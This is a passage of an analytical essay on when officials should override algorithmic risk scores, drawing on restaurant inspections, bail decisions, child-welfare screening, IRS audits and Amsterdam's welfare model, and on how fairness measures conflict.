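That figure assumes that the restaurants inspectors skipped were as dirty as the ones they visited, and because of selective labels nobody knows whether they were. Inspectors may have visited only the bad restaurants among the algorithms' picks. Glaeser and colleagues found that the visited restaurants did not come from higher up the algorithms' rankings, but this is only partly reassuring, because the rankings would not show whether inspectors were using private information to choose.

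Inspectors skipped 148 of the algorithms' picks. If the aim is to find violations, they were right to do so only if those kitchens would have averaged less than the 6.8 points that inspectors found at their own picks. The algorithms' picks that they did visit averaged 11.8. Inspectors would therefore have needed to be very good at spotting clean kitchens on the algorithms' lists but fairly poor at spotting dirty ones for their own, which is possible but unlikely.

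A more serious doubt is whether the rankings show which restaurants inspectors thought were dirtiest. The head inspector asked them for the order in which they intended to visit. The department did tell inspectors to put high-risk restaurants first, but they probably also considered driving when planning their day.

### The reasons inspectors gave

When city staff asked inspectors afterwards why they had departed from the list, the most common explanation was that it took no account of driving distance. The records do not support this explanation. One of the algorithms' picks was often closer to the inspectors than the restaurant they drove to next.

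The inspectors also do not seem to have been catching up on overdue visits. Their own picks had gone 181 days since the last inspection, compared with 165 and 153 days for the algorithms' picks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They were not looking for more serious problems either, because the algorithms' picks had slightly more violations at every level of seriousness. Inspectors gave no clear priority to restaurants with more Yelp reviews, where a hazard might reach more customers.

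The restaurants that inspectors picked had been open for 7.3 years on average, compared with 3.2 and 1.7 years for the two algorithms' picks. According to people involved in the pilot, inspectors regarded older restaurants, cheap ones, chains and seafood restaurants as riskier. These rules of thumb probably helped when inspectors had nothing else to go on, but once the city had a better ranking, they led inspectors away from it. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because apart from age the differences were small. Favouritism towards owners is a less likely explanation, because inspectors changed neighbourhoods every two years.

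Kim and colleagues are a little less critical of the inspectors than the drafts were. They write that inspectors overrode the recommendations partly to serve the department's other aims, but still find that outcomes did not improve.

They also interviewed 55 inspection departments. Some had run pilots that used data to set priorities, and every one gave its inspectors considerable authority over where to go. The 2022 draft describes 29 of these interviews in more detail. Over 70% of departments rated discretion as very important. One manager gave the example of restaurants near a baseball stadium, which fall behind on hygiene when the season starts. Two departments valued discretion because it protects inspectors from burnout. In one department that offered algorithmic recommendations, 39% of the 36 inspectors had never used them.

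The stadium example is a good argument for listening to inspectors, but the formula could include the baseball calendar, just as it could include a change of ownership. Boston kept exploring targeting for a few years, then returned to a system that relied on complaints and the required number of visits.

### Better evidence from bail courts

Bail judges make a similar decision, and the records of their decisions are much better. A judge decides whether a person charged with a crime goes home or waits in jail until trial, and in many American courts an algorithm recommends one or the other. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 such cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The 62 judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

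By law these judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime, so no other aim can justify their decisions. Also, people other than the judges record missed hearings and new arrests, whereas restaurant inspectors record violations themselves.

The selective labels problem remains, because a court learns whether a defendant misbehaves only if the judge releases that person. Without further information, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on how many of the jailed defendants, from none to all, would have misbehaved if released.

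Angelova and colleagues narrow this range by comparing judges. Judges rotate through shifts, so those working at similar times see similar defendants, but some release about 70% of them and others more than 95%. The researchers take all defendants whose risk score is below some cutoff. For each judge, they calculate what share of this group was released and what share of those released then misbehaved. They plot the judges on a graph, draw a straight line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. If everyone were released, no outcome would be missing, so the line at that point estimates what share of the whole group would have misbehaved.

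Repeating this for different cutoffs shows what misconduct rate the algorithm would have achieved at any given release rate. The cost of a judge's overrides is then

cost = (judge's misconduct rate) − (algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate)

Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants and 130 of them misbehave, a rate of 16.3%. If the 800 defendants with the lowest scores would have had a rate of 13.8%, the overrides raised the rate by 2.5 percentage points. Because the comparison holds the release rate fixed, it shows no increase for a judge who is more lenient than the algorithm but releases people in the same order. The measure therefore separates mistakes about who is risky from disagreements about how much risk to accept.

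By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10% did better. On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The abstract of the journal version by Angelova and colleagues gives the same percentages of judges.

The working paper also estimates that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have done by releasing people at random. That figure deserves more caution. The released defendants had a misconduct rate of 15.9%, and the extended line puts the rate for all defendants at 14.7%. Since 83% went free, the people in jail would have had a rate of

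(14.7 − 0.83 × 15.9) / 0.17 ≈ 9%

which would mean that the judges had, on the whole, jailed the safer defendants. But if the 14.7% is wrong by one point, the 9% is wrong by about six. The margin of error on the 69% is accordingly wide, running from roughly 40% to 97%.

The finding that most judges do worse than the algorithm is more robust. It holds when the researchers count only missed hearings, only new arrests or only violent ones, and when they weight each offence by its cost to society. When they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for the judges beyond that point, they still found that at least 87% did worse.

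The 90% figure applies to one algorithm in one city, and other courts have produced different results. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a study of another bail algorithm that made more errors than the judges did because it recommended cash bail too readily. The review also reports an estimate, based on weaker assumptions about what judges want, that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct.

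### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, so an agency cannot find its best inspectors by counting overrides. The count was more informative in a hiring study cited by Angelova and colleagues, in which managers who often overrode a job test ended up with worse recruits.

Years of experience made no detectable difference among the judges, and neither did a law degree, sex or political party. Only police work did, with former police officers less likely to be among the better judges. With 62 judges, a modest effect of experience could have gone unnoticed. Still, the result is a reason for caution about giving inspectors more freedom simply for long service. Bail judges get little of the prompt feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought necessary for skill.

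Both groups of judges used the recorded facts, such as previous arrests, in nearly the same way. The researchers showed this by modelling each group's habits, much as Goldberg did with clinicians. They fitted each model to the group's own decisions, using only the facts the algorithm had, and estimated how the judges would have done if they had always followed those habits. The two models performed almost identically. The better judges beat their model, which suggests that they were adding something useful from outside the algorithm's data. The other judges did worse than their model, so whatever they added was mostly noise.

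Some of that noise is visible in the case reports. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact helps much in predicting risk. They were also more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, even though such a charge is a warning sign. In a survey, they gave more weight to demographic facts such as race, while the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money.

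The weaker judges also overreacted to bad news. After a defendant out on bail was arrested for murder or another serious violent crime, their release rate in unrelated cases fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly moved.

These comparisons are less exact than they sound, because the "better" group includes every judge whose chance of being worse than the algorithm was below 90%, even some who were probably worse. But judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, which would not happen if the differences were luck.

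### From courtrooms to kitchens

An inspection agency could try the same method on its existing records. The method requires inspectors who are assigned similar firms by rota or at random, which some tax offices may be able to arrange. Boston would not meet this condition, because each inspector had a separate neighbourhood.

Low visit rates would be a greater obstacle. Suppose that inspectors who visit 10% of the low-ranked restaurants find violations on 20% of those visits, and inspectors who visit 40% find them on 14%. A straight line through these points puts the violation rate for all low-ranked restaurants at 2%, but a gentle curve through them could just as well put it at 10%. The bail study faced this problem less because many judges released nearly everyone, so the line had to be extended only a short distance.

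The agency would also have to separate finding violations from recording them. A strict inspector writes up more violations than a lenient one would in the same kitchen, and so would look better at choosing where to inspect. Having a colleague inspect a sample of the same premises would help to correct for this.

We should not expect the 90% figure to hold for inspectors. Bail judges in this city usually decided from a short report before the hearing, and the hearing lasted less than five minutes. An inspector in a kitchen has far more private information than those judges had. An inspector choosing addresses from an office is in a much more similar position to the judges, and Boston's results for that task are consistent with the bail results.

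Bad news about one site is also likely to affect how inspectors judge others. After a fatal fire at one chemical plant, an inspector may well escalate cases at other plants, even ones that have nothing in common with it. If the fire exposed a fault in a valve that the other plants also use, that is a good reason for an upward override. But if it only made fires easier to imagine, the extra visits would do more good elsewhere.

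### When the score itself is wrong

Officials have a much better record of noticing when a score is wrong. Since August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a risk score to help staff on its child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. The score runs from 1 to 20 and draws on hundreds of facts from public records. The county later discovered that database searches sometimes returned zero when there was something to find, so staff had been seeing wrong scores.

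The same fault would matter in the imaginary city. The restaurant with two past violations, one complaint and a visit a year ago scores 0.55. If the search for past violations wrongly returns zero, its score falls to 0.20 and it drops off the inspection list. An inspector who remembers the violations would put it back.

Similarly, De-Arteaga and colleagues showed in 2020 that hotline staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a follow-up study by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova with a firmer statistical method, reached the same conclusion. Staff were particularly good at avoiding the more dangerous mistake of dismissing a call because its score was wrongly low. They showed a slight tendency to accept wrong scores when the system required a supervisor's approval to drop a case, which suggests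 that making overrides harder also discourages some of the good ones.

The researchers could measure this because they recalculated each score from correct data and compared it with the one on the screen. Any agency that finds an error in its own data can do the same with its old cases. It does not need to know what happened in the cases that staff dropped, so selective labels are less of an obstacle. But the method shows only that staff's decisions were closer to the correct score than to the faulty one, not that staff would have improved on a score without errors.

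Hotline staff had heard the call and could look at the family's records, so they had two independent ways to notice that a score of 4 made no sense. An inspector who sees only a name and a number on a list can't check the number in either way.

### Overrides that fall on one group

In Allegheny County, staff discretion also narrowed a racial gap. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites a study which found that the gap between Black and white children in the share of calls investigated was 9% when staff used their judgement, and would have been 20% if they had followed the algorithm alone.

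Discretion had the opposite effect in Kentucky. Alex Albright studied a bail reform there that gave judges a default decision based on a risk score. Lee and colleagues report that judges overrode the default to impose harsher conditions more often on Black defendants than on comparable white ones. Fogliato and colleagues add a second cause of the racial gap, that judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more closely. That difference between counties would have widened the statewide gap even if every judge had treated Black and white defendants alike.

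An agency can look for the same pattern by comparing how often inspectors override within each band of scores, across groups of owners and across offices. A difference is a reason to investigate but does not prove bias, because inspectors may have had sound private information about some firms. If they did, their harsher overrides should uncover violations at least as often in the group that receives more such overrides as in other groups.

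### Do people and algorithms do better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, and targeting inspections is a decision-making task. These results don't support the usual reason agencies keep inspectors in charge, which is that they expect an inspector and an algorithm together to do better than either alone.

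The results behind the average depended on whether people or the AI were better to begin with. Adding the AI improved the results where people were better, but adding people made them worse where the AI was better. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when advice about it is bad. If the same holds for inspections, Senegal's tax inspectors might have gained from being shown the risk score as advice, and Boston's restaurant inspectors would have found more violations by following the list. The experiments were published between 2020 and 2023 and mostly studied tasks far from regulation, so they can guide an agency's expectations but can't replace its own figures.

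In real institutions, showing experts a score often changes very little. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised field trial of a risk score in court, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the score followed it 70% of the time, but their error rates were no different from other judges' rates. The review found that experts often overrode scores throughout this research, but it found little evidence about when overriding helps.

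Lee and colleagues tested how much experts respond to a score in university admissions. A selective American university had two models for rating applicants. The models were equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73% of applicants. During the 2022 admissions round, the researchers randomly chose which model's score admissions officers saw for each of 19,545 applications. Where the models disagreed, applicants were 0.4 percentage points more likely to be admitted if officers saw the higher score, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

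Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that professional judgement protects applicants from arbitrary differences between models. The protection may be weaker than that suggests, because only about 4% of these applicants got in and the margin of error allows an effect of up to 1.1 percentage points, which would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter. Officers who are unmoved by an arbitrary score may also be equally unmoved by an informative one. An agency whose inspectors behave like this has paid for a model that does not affect their decisions.

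### Telling good overrides from bad ones

Overrides that correct an error are the easiest to defend, because someone else can check them. If an inspector says the database has lost a restaurant's violations, a clerk can look them up. An agency has little reason to make inspectors wait for permission in such cases. It should still ask them to report the error, since the same fault may have lowered other restaurants' scores.

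Private information is harder to check in advance, but Meehl's remedy of recording and counting still works if it is applied to each reason separately. Suppose that inspectors add 60 low-ranked restaurants in a year because staff there had recently walked out, and find serious violations at 24 of them. That hit rate of 40% is well above the 28% chance at the last restaurant on the imaginary city's list, so a recent walkout is a good reason to override the ranking. If they find serious violations at only 9, or 15%, it is a poor reason.

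Inspectors often mistake habit for private information, and the method from the bail study can help tell the two apart. If a model can predict most of an inspector's overrides from facts already in the database, such as a restaurant's age or whether it belongs to a chain, the inspector is mostly using information available to the algorithm. The agency can then check whether those facts predict violations among restaurants with the same score. If older restaurants have more violations than their scores imply, the habit was sound and the formula should account for age. Otherwise, the inspector should drop the habit.

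Officials sometimes override a score for reasons unrelated to prediction. Lee and colleagues cite a study of sentencing in Virginia in which judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high risk scores. Those judges may have agreed that a 19-year-old was likely to reoffend and still thought youth was a reason for mercy. If the defendant did reoffend, that would not show the judges were wrong, because they were pursuing an aim that the score leaves out.

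The agency or the law decides whether such an aim is legitimate, but inspection data can often show whether an override serves it. For example, if every inspection takes an hour, an inspector might choose between a restaurant an hour's drive away, where she expects to find 12 points, and one ten minutes away, where she expects 8. The distant restaurant yields 6 points per hour of work, including the drive, and the near one about 6.9. She is right to go to the near one, even though a list based on violations alone ranks it lower. Boston's inspectors could have made this argument if they had been driving to nearer restaurants.

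## Can fairness be turned into a formula?

The judges who were lenient with young defendants were pursuing an aim that their risk score left out. Fairness between groups is another such aim. An agency might prefer to build it into the score rather than rely on inspectors to correct unfair results case by case, and computer scientists have proposed dozens of formulas for this. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argued that no such formula can replace European Union discrimination law, because the law contains no fixed test that a programmer could copy.

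Direct discrimination means treating people worse because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination arises when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. A risk score that does not use ethnicity can still raise this problem, for example by flagging far more of the restaurants owned by one ethnic group. Most of the cases that Wachter and colleagues discuss concern jobs and pensions, so they show how courts think about fairness but are not precedents on inspections.

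### What courts decide case by case

Someone claiming indirect discrimination has to show that a rule harms a protected group significantly more than other people in a similar situation. The other side then has to answer, usually by arguing that the rule serves a legitimate aim and is necessary and proportionate. Judges have to make choices at each step.

Courts must decide who is in a similar situation. In one case the European Court of Justice rejected figures showing that most part-time workers in Berlin were women, because the disputed rule covered the whole of Germany. In another, it would not treat a borrower's country of birth as a stand-in for ethnic origin, and asked for a concrete comparison between ethnic groups. A Swedish court was more generous, accepting that a language requirement could disadvantage anyone who was not Swedish, although it found the requirement justified. If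 restaurant owners complained about a risk score, a court would have to decide whether to compare them with every restaurant owner in the city or only with owners of the same kind of restaurant.

Judges also decide how large a gap has to be to suggest discrimination. EU law uses the terms "considerably more" or "far more" people without giving a number. The court has found a presumption of discrimination where women made up 80%, 87% or 89% of those affected, while one of its advisers thought 60% would probably not be enough. A smaller gap may be enough if it has lasted a long time.

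Whether a gap is justified depends on the aim and the alternatives. Saving money alone is unlikely to justify it, so an agency would do better to argue that its score finds dangerous kitchens and that no method with a smaller gap would find as many.

Wachter and colleagues call this approach "contextual equality" and regard its flexibility as a strength. A rule that disadvantages part-time workers mainly affects women as long as most part-time workers are women, but that may change as working patterns shift. A judge can take such a change into account, while a threshold written into code stays the same until someone updates it.

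A legislature could always write down a number, so it is a strong claim that fairness cannot be turned into a formula. US guidelines from 1978 contain such a number in the four-fifths rule, under which a hiring test looks suspect if one group's success rate is below 80% of the most successful group's. A computer can easily apply that rule. Wachter and colleagues have a stronger argument about authority. They hold that only courts, legislators and regulators have the democratic legitimacy to decide how much inequality is acceptable, and that a software developer who picks a threshold takes that decision away from them.

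Fairness can still be measured, but people have to decide what level is acceptable. In the same way, an inspector's thermometer measures how warm a fridge is, but people set the legal limit. Wachter and colleagues want agencies to measure disparities routinely, as an early warning, because people can no longer rely on noticing unfairness for themselves. A restaurant owner, for example, cannot see other owners' risk scores the way a worker can see which colleagues get promoted.

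### Why the mathematics does not choose

Reasonable formulas for fairness conflict, even when an agency has full authority to pick one. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a score that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The company behind the score replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same share of those rated high risk in each group went on to reoffend.

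Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that they had to be. Call the share of a group that is in violation p. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are in violation, which equals the hit rate if inspectors visit every flagged firm and no others. The miss rate is the share of violators that the score fails to flag. Then

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

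If two groups have the same precision and miss rate but different values of p, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose a score has a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.3 for each of two groups of 3,000 firms.

| | Group with 20% in violation | Group with 40% in violation |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in violation | 600 | 1,200 |
| Violators flagged | 420 | 840 |
| All firms flagged | 700 | 1,400 |
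| Compliant firms flagged | 280 of 2,400 | 560 of 1,800 |
| False positive rate | 12% | 31% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and violators are equally likely to be missed. Yet a compliant firm in the second group is well over twice as likely to get an undeserved inspection as a compliant firm in the first, although it has behaved no worse.

The agency could remove that difference, but only by creating another. If it set the false positive rate at 20% for both groups and kept the miss rate at 30%, precision would be 47% in the first group and 70% in the second. An inspector who knew this would have a reason to take flags on the second group more seriously, which is the kind of unequal treatment the agency was trying to avoid. It could instead keep precision at 60% and lower the second group's false positive rate to 12%, but it would then miss 74% of that group's violators, which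 those firms' customers might consider unfair.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores that have no cutoff. It considers three conditions: a score of 30% should mean a 30% chance of violation in each group, the average score of violators should be the same in each group, and so should the average score of compliant firms.

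The conflict between these conditions takes only a few lines to show. Let x be the average score of violators and y the average score of compliant firms. If the scores mean what they say, a group's average score equals its violation rate, so

p = p × x + (1 − p) × y

which rearranges to

p / (1 − p) = y / (1 − x)

If x and y are the same for both groups, the right-hand side is the same, so p must be too. The only other possibility is perfect prediction, where every violator scores 1 and every compliant firm scores 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that meeting the three conditions approximately requires nearly equal violation rates or nearly perfect prediction, so relaxing each condition slightly does not solve the problem.

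Which condition matters most depends on what happens after a flag. If a flag leads to a short visit, an agency might care most that flags are equally reliable across groups. If a flag freezes a family's benefits, a high false positive rate in one group is much harder to defend. The equations don't measure the harm a mistake does, and Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one.

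Regulators also can't calculate the false positive rate, because it depends on whether firms that nobody visited were compliant, a problem known as selective labels. And if inspectors have always searched one group's kitchens more thoroughly, that may explain part of the recorded gap between 20% and 40%.

### Comparing like with like

Wachter and colleagues recommend conditional demographic disparity, a measure that does not require knowing who actually broke the rules. Demographic disparity compares a group's share of the people treated badly with its share of the people treated well. The conditional version makes the same comparison within categories of similar cases.

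Suppose a city has 800 restaurants, half with owners from group A and half with owners from group B. Its score flags 50% of takeaways and 10% of sit-down restaurants, whoever owns them.

| | Owned by A | A flagged | Owned by B | B flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeaways | 100 | 50 | 300 | 150 |
| Sit-down restaurants | 300 | 30 | 100 | 10 |
| Total | 400 | 80 | 400 | 160 |

B owners have 160 of the 240 flagged restaurants (67%) but only 240 of the 560 others (43%), which is a large demographic disparity. Within each type of restaurant, however, there is no disparity. B owners have 75% of both flagged and unflagged takeaways, and 25% of both flagged and unflagged sit-down restaurants. The overall disparity arises because B owners are more likely to run takeaways, which the score flags more often.

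The measure can also show the size of any remaining gap. If the score flagged 35 of A's takeaways and 165 of B's, B owners would have 82.5% of the flagged takeaways and 67.5% of the unflagged ones, a gap of 15 percentage points. Sit-down restaurants would still have no gap. The average gap, weighted by the number of restaurants of each type, would be 7.5 points. Wachter and colleagues prefer a figure like this to a significance test, which can detect differences too small to matter in a large data set.

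The classic real example is a 1975 study of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. When the researchers looked for the departments responsible, they found none with a significant bias against women. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. In figures for six departments, women made up 32% of those admitted and 46% of those rejected, but after adjusting for department the shares were 42% and 40%.

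The adjustment is only as fair as the categories it uses. If takeaways have more violations because they store more food in smaller kitchens, restaurant type is a reasonable basis for comparison, and the city has a good answer to B owners who complain. But suppose B owners run takeaways because banks refuse them the larger loans needed to open a dining room, or takeaways have worse records because earlier inspectors distrusted their owners. Comparing takeaways only with takeaways would then hide the unfairness. The arithmetic is the same in each case, so somebody has to decide whether restaurant type is a legitimate basis for comparison.

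An agency that wants a reassuring answer can also choose narrower categories. If it compared only restaurants serving the same cuisine, and nearly all the owners in each category belonged to one group, it would have almost nobody to compare them with. Testing many categories, on the other hand, makes a fair score more likely to fail by chance. If the score has a 5% chance of failing in any one category, it has a 64% chance of failing in at least one of 20. Wachter and colleagues therefore advise testing a category on its own only if there was good reason to suspect it before anyone looked at the figures.

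The measure can also miss real unfairness, because it ignores which takeaways are in violation. Suppose that 60% of A's takeaways and 20% of B's have a serious violation, and the score flags half of each group. The conditional disparity is zero, yet at least 90 of the 150 flagged B takeaways must be compliant, while all 50 of the flagged A takeaways could be in violation. Random inspections would reveal this difference.

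Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) classify fairness measures by how they treat existing inequality in a companion article, *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*. A "bias preserving" measure takes the past as its standard, for example by checking that a score reproduces past inspection findings equally well for each group. If those findings were unfair, the score can pass the check and still be unfair. A "bias transforming" measure does not accept the existing pattern as correct. Wachter et al. recommend bias transforming measures because they read EU law as aiming to reduce inequality as well as to avoid adding to it. An agency with a different view of the law's purpose might choose differently, so choosing a measure also means taking a position on what equality requires.

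### What the tax score was told to find

An agency makes another choice about fairness when it decides what its score should predict. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, examined about 148 million US tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for the 2014 tax year. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record race, so they inferred it from names and neighbourhoods. They estimated that Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely as others to be audited, although the selection process did not use race.

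There was also a large gap among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers. To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues used audits of randomly chosen taxpayers, which avoid the selective labels problem. They simulated several ways of choosing which claimants to audit, keeping the total number of audits the same.

| How claimants are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
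|---|---|---|
| IRS practice, 2014 tax year | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Highest predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Highest predicted underreported tax of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |

Ranking claimants by how much credit they had wrongly claimed nearly reproduced the actual disparity, while ranking them by all the tax they had failed to report reversed it. According to public documents, the main IRS programme for auditing these claimants looks for overclaimed credits, so Elzayn and colleagues conclude that this aim was an important cause of the disparity.

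The two aims lead to different kinds of taxpayer. Overclaimed credits often come from claiming a child who does not meet the rules. About 27% of Black claimants' returns contain this error, compared with 16% of others'. Family circumstances probably explain part of the difference, because people cannot claim an unmarried partner's child even if they help to support the child, and marriage rates are lower among Black Americans. The largest sums of unreported tax come from people who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the credit, and those people are disproportionately not Black.

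This case also shows that the size of an unjustified disparity depends on which taxpayers are treated as comparable. Among claimants who underreported similar amounts of tax in total, Black taxpayers still faced more audits. Differences in overclaimed credits account for only part of the gap. Someone who thinks the IRS should care about lost revenue, whatever its source, will therefore see a larger unjustified disparity than someone who thinks that protecting benefit programmes from improper claims is a proper aim in itself.

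The IRS did have a practical reason for its choice. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income cost about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants, because checking business accounts takes longer and needs more skilled staff. Changing the aim would raise the share of audits involving such claimants from 3% to 93%, and the average cost of an audit from about $33 to about $345. The average audit would find $10,164 of unreported tax instead of $5,952. The change is clearly worthwhile if the number of audits is fixed. If the budget is fixed instead, the cheaper audits find roughly six times as much unreported tax per dollar on these averages, though an agency that could afford only a few of the expensive audits would start with the most lucrative. The cheaper audits also put more of the burden on poor families, whose refunds the IRS typically freezes until the audit is over.

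An auditor could hardly have discovered any of this, since auditors see one return at a time and returns don't state the taxpayer's race. An auditor who suspected a problem could drop a few cases, but the score would keep selecting the same kinds of taxpayer. Correcting the disparity meant measuring it across the whole system and then reconsidering the aim of the scoring.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair score

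Amsterdam tried to make its welfare model fair before using it for real decisions. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Caseworkers had been making that choice, and more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong. The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits. It left out sex, nationality and age, as well as details such as postcodes that might stand in for ethnicity.

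Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out how the first version treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 35% | 53% |
| Share of applicants wrongly flagged | 14% | 18% |
| Share of applicants with sound applications flagged (false positive rate) | 26% | 44% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |

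The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but harsher on Dutch applicants by the last, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the others merited investigation, so Chouldechova's equation applies and at least some of these gaps were unavoidable.

The city wanted the model to wrongly flag the same share of applicants in every group, because it considered wrongful investigations the main harm and thought each group should bear them equally. That aim is defensible, but an honest applicant might prefer to equalise the risk among applicants whose papers were in order. Non-Dutch applicants were about 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged on the city's measure, and about 1.7 times as likely when only applicants whose papers were in order were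 counted.

To correct the model, analysts reweighted the past cases used to fit it. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants who had merited investigation and more to those who had not, and did the opposite for Western applicants. The gap on the city's chosen measure almost closed. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants.

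In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. In November 2023 the city official in charge of social affairs announced that the pilot would stop, and the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists the tool as out of use.

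Part of the failure had little to do with fairness. More than half of the cases in the training data had merited investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so a cutoff that suited the old data flagged too many real applicants. Some of the new bias may also have been chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, which is 22% more. A gap at least that large would appear about 8% of the time even if the model's underlying error rate were the same for both sexes. A city that tests several groups on a few months of applications should expect some gaps of this size. The project's manager wanted a longer test, which would have helped distinguish bias from chance, but each extra month would have exposed real applicants to a model that had shown no benefit.

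The city then returned to screening by caseworkers. In its earlier test, they too had wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. The two accounts differ on whether caseworkers also screened the pilot applications. If they did not, the city could not tell whether caseworkers would have treated the same applicants more fairly.

### The case for writing fairness down

Amsterdam learned about its caseworkers' bias because it was building a model to replace them. This supports the view that an agency should state its fairness standard as a formula, even an imperfect one. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked the journalists why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human decision-makers. Amsterdam had corrected the model for bias at least once, but nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers systematically. The city promised a report on staff bias and has postponed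 it several times.

Kleinberg and colleagues point out that their theorem holds equally for scores that people assign, so human judgement does not avoid the mathematical conflict either. An inspector who ranks restaurants by instinct is also trading false alarms in one group against missed violations in another, without telling anyone how, and perhaps differently on different days. An agency cannot rerun the inspector's reasoning on old cases to see what it did, as it can with a formula.

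Judges are not very consistent about fairness either. The European Court of Justice has said that the best approach is to compare how a rule affects both groups, but it has often looked only at the people harmed, or only at those who benefit. Looking only at the people harmed can leave minorities with less protection. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a company with 100 white and 10 Black employees, and a rule that harms 10 of each. Black employees are only half of those harmed, so a court that asked only whether they were a majority would find no problem, even though the rule harms every Black employee and a tenth of the white ones. Wachter and colleagues defend the courts' freedom to interpret the figures, but want the same figures produced in every case.

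People can also make specific objections to a written formula, which would be much harder with a caseworker's judgement. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which represents people on benefits, persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to leave out age. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate, warned that correcting for nationality as a whole could leave the model unfair to migrant women. Journalists later tested the code and found the problem with parents.

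These arguments make a persuasive case for measuring fairness and publishing the result, but a weaker one for letting the formula decide. The Participation Council ultimately opposed the whole experiment, arguing that it affected fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Adjusting the error rates would not have answered that objection. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, complained that the council had been told about the project rather than asked to vote on it, and said that questions such as what counts as bias belong to politics and ethics.

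People can contest a formula only if they can see it. Amsterdam released its code, but the IRS keeps its methods confidential so that taxpayers cannot learn how to avoid an audit. Any inspection agency has the same worry, but it could still publish its fairness measure and the results for each group. These would reveal much less about how to escape inspection than the score's weights would.

Legal scholars continue to warn against letting a measure replace the judgement it was meant to inform. *Governing by Proxies* (Losito, 2026) argues that EU administration increasingly turns open-ended legal ideas, such as vulnerability and risk, into indicators, including in welfare and tax enforcement. The written law stays the same, but whoever designs the indicator makes much of the real decision, and the people affected find it harder to challenge. In the restaurant example, the designer would be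 the analyst who chose "takeaway" as a category, perhaps years before an owner complained.

Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* in 2026, doubts that technical corrections can prevent discrimination, partly because one can establish it only after it has happened. She would rather deal with its causes than make an adjustment at the end, and suggests that it may be better to prevent fraud. The tax case gives her argument some support, since clearer rules on who may claim a child might prevent errors that no adjustment to the audit score could. But an agency still has to choose whom to inspect while it waits for better rules, and it is better to measure the effects of that choice than to guess them.

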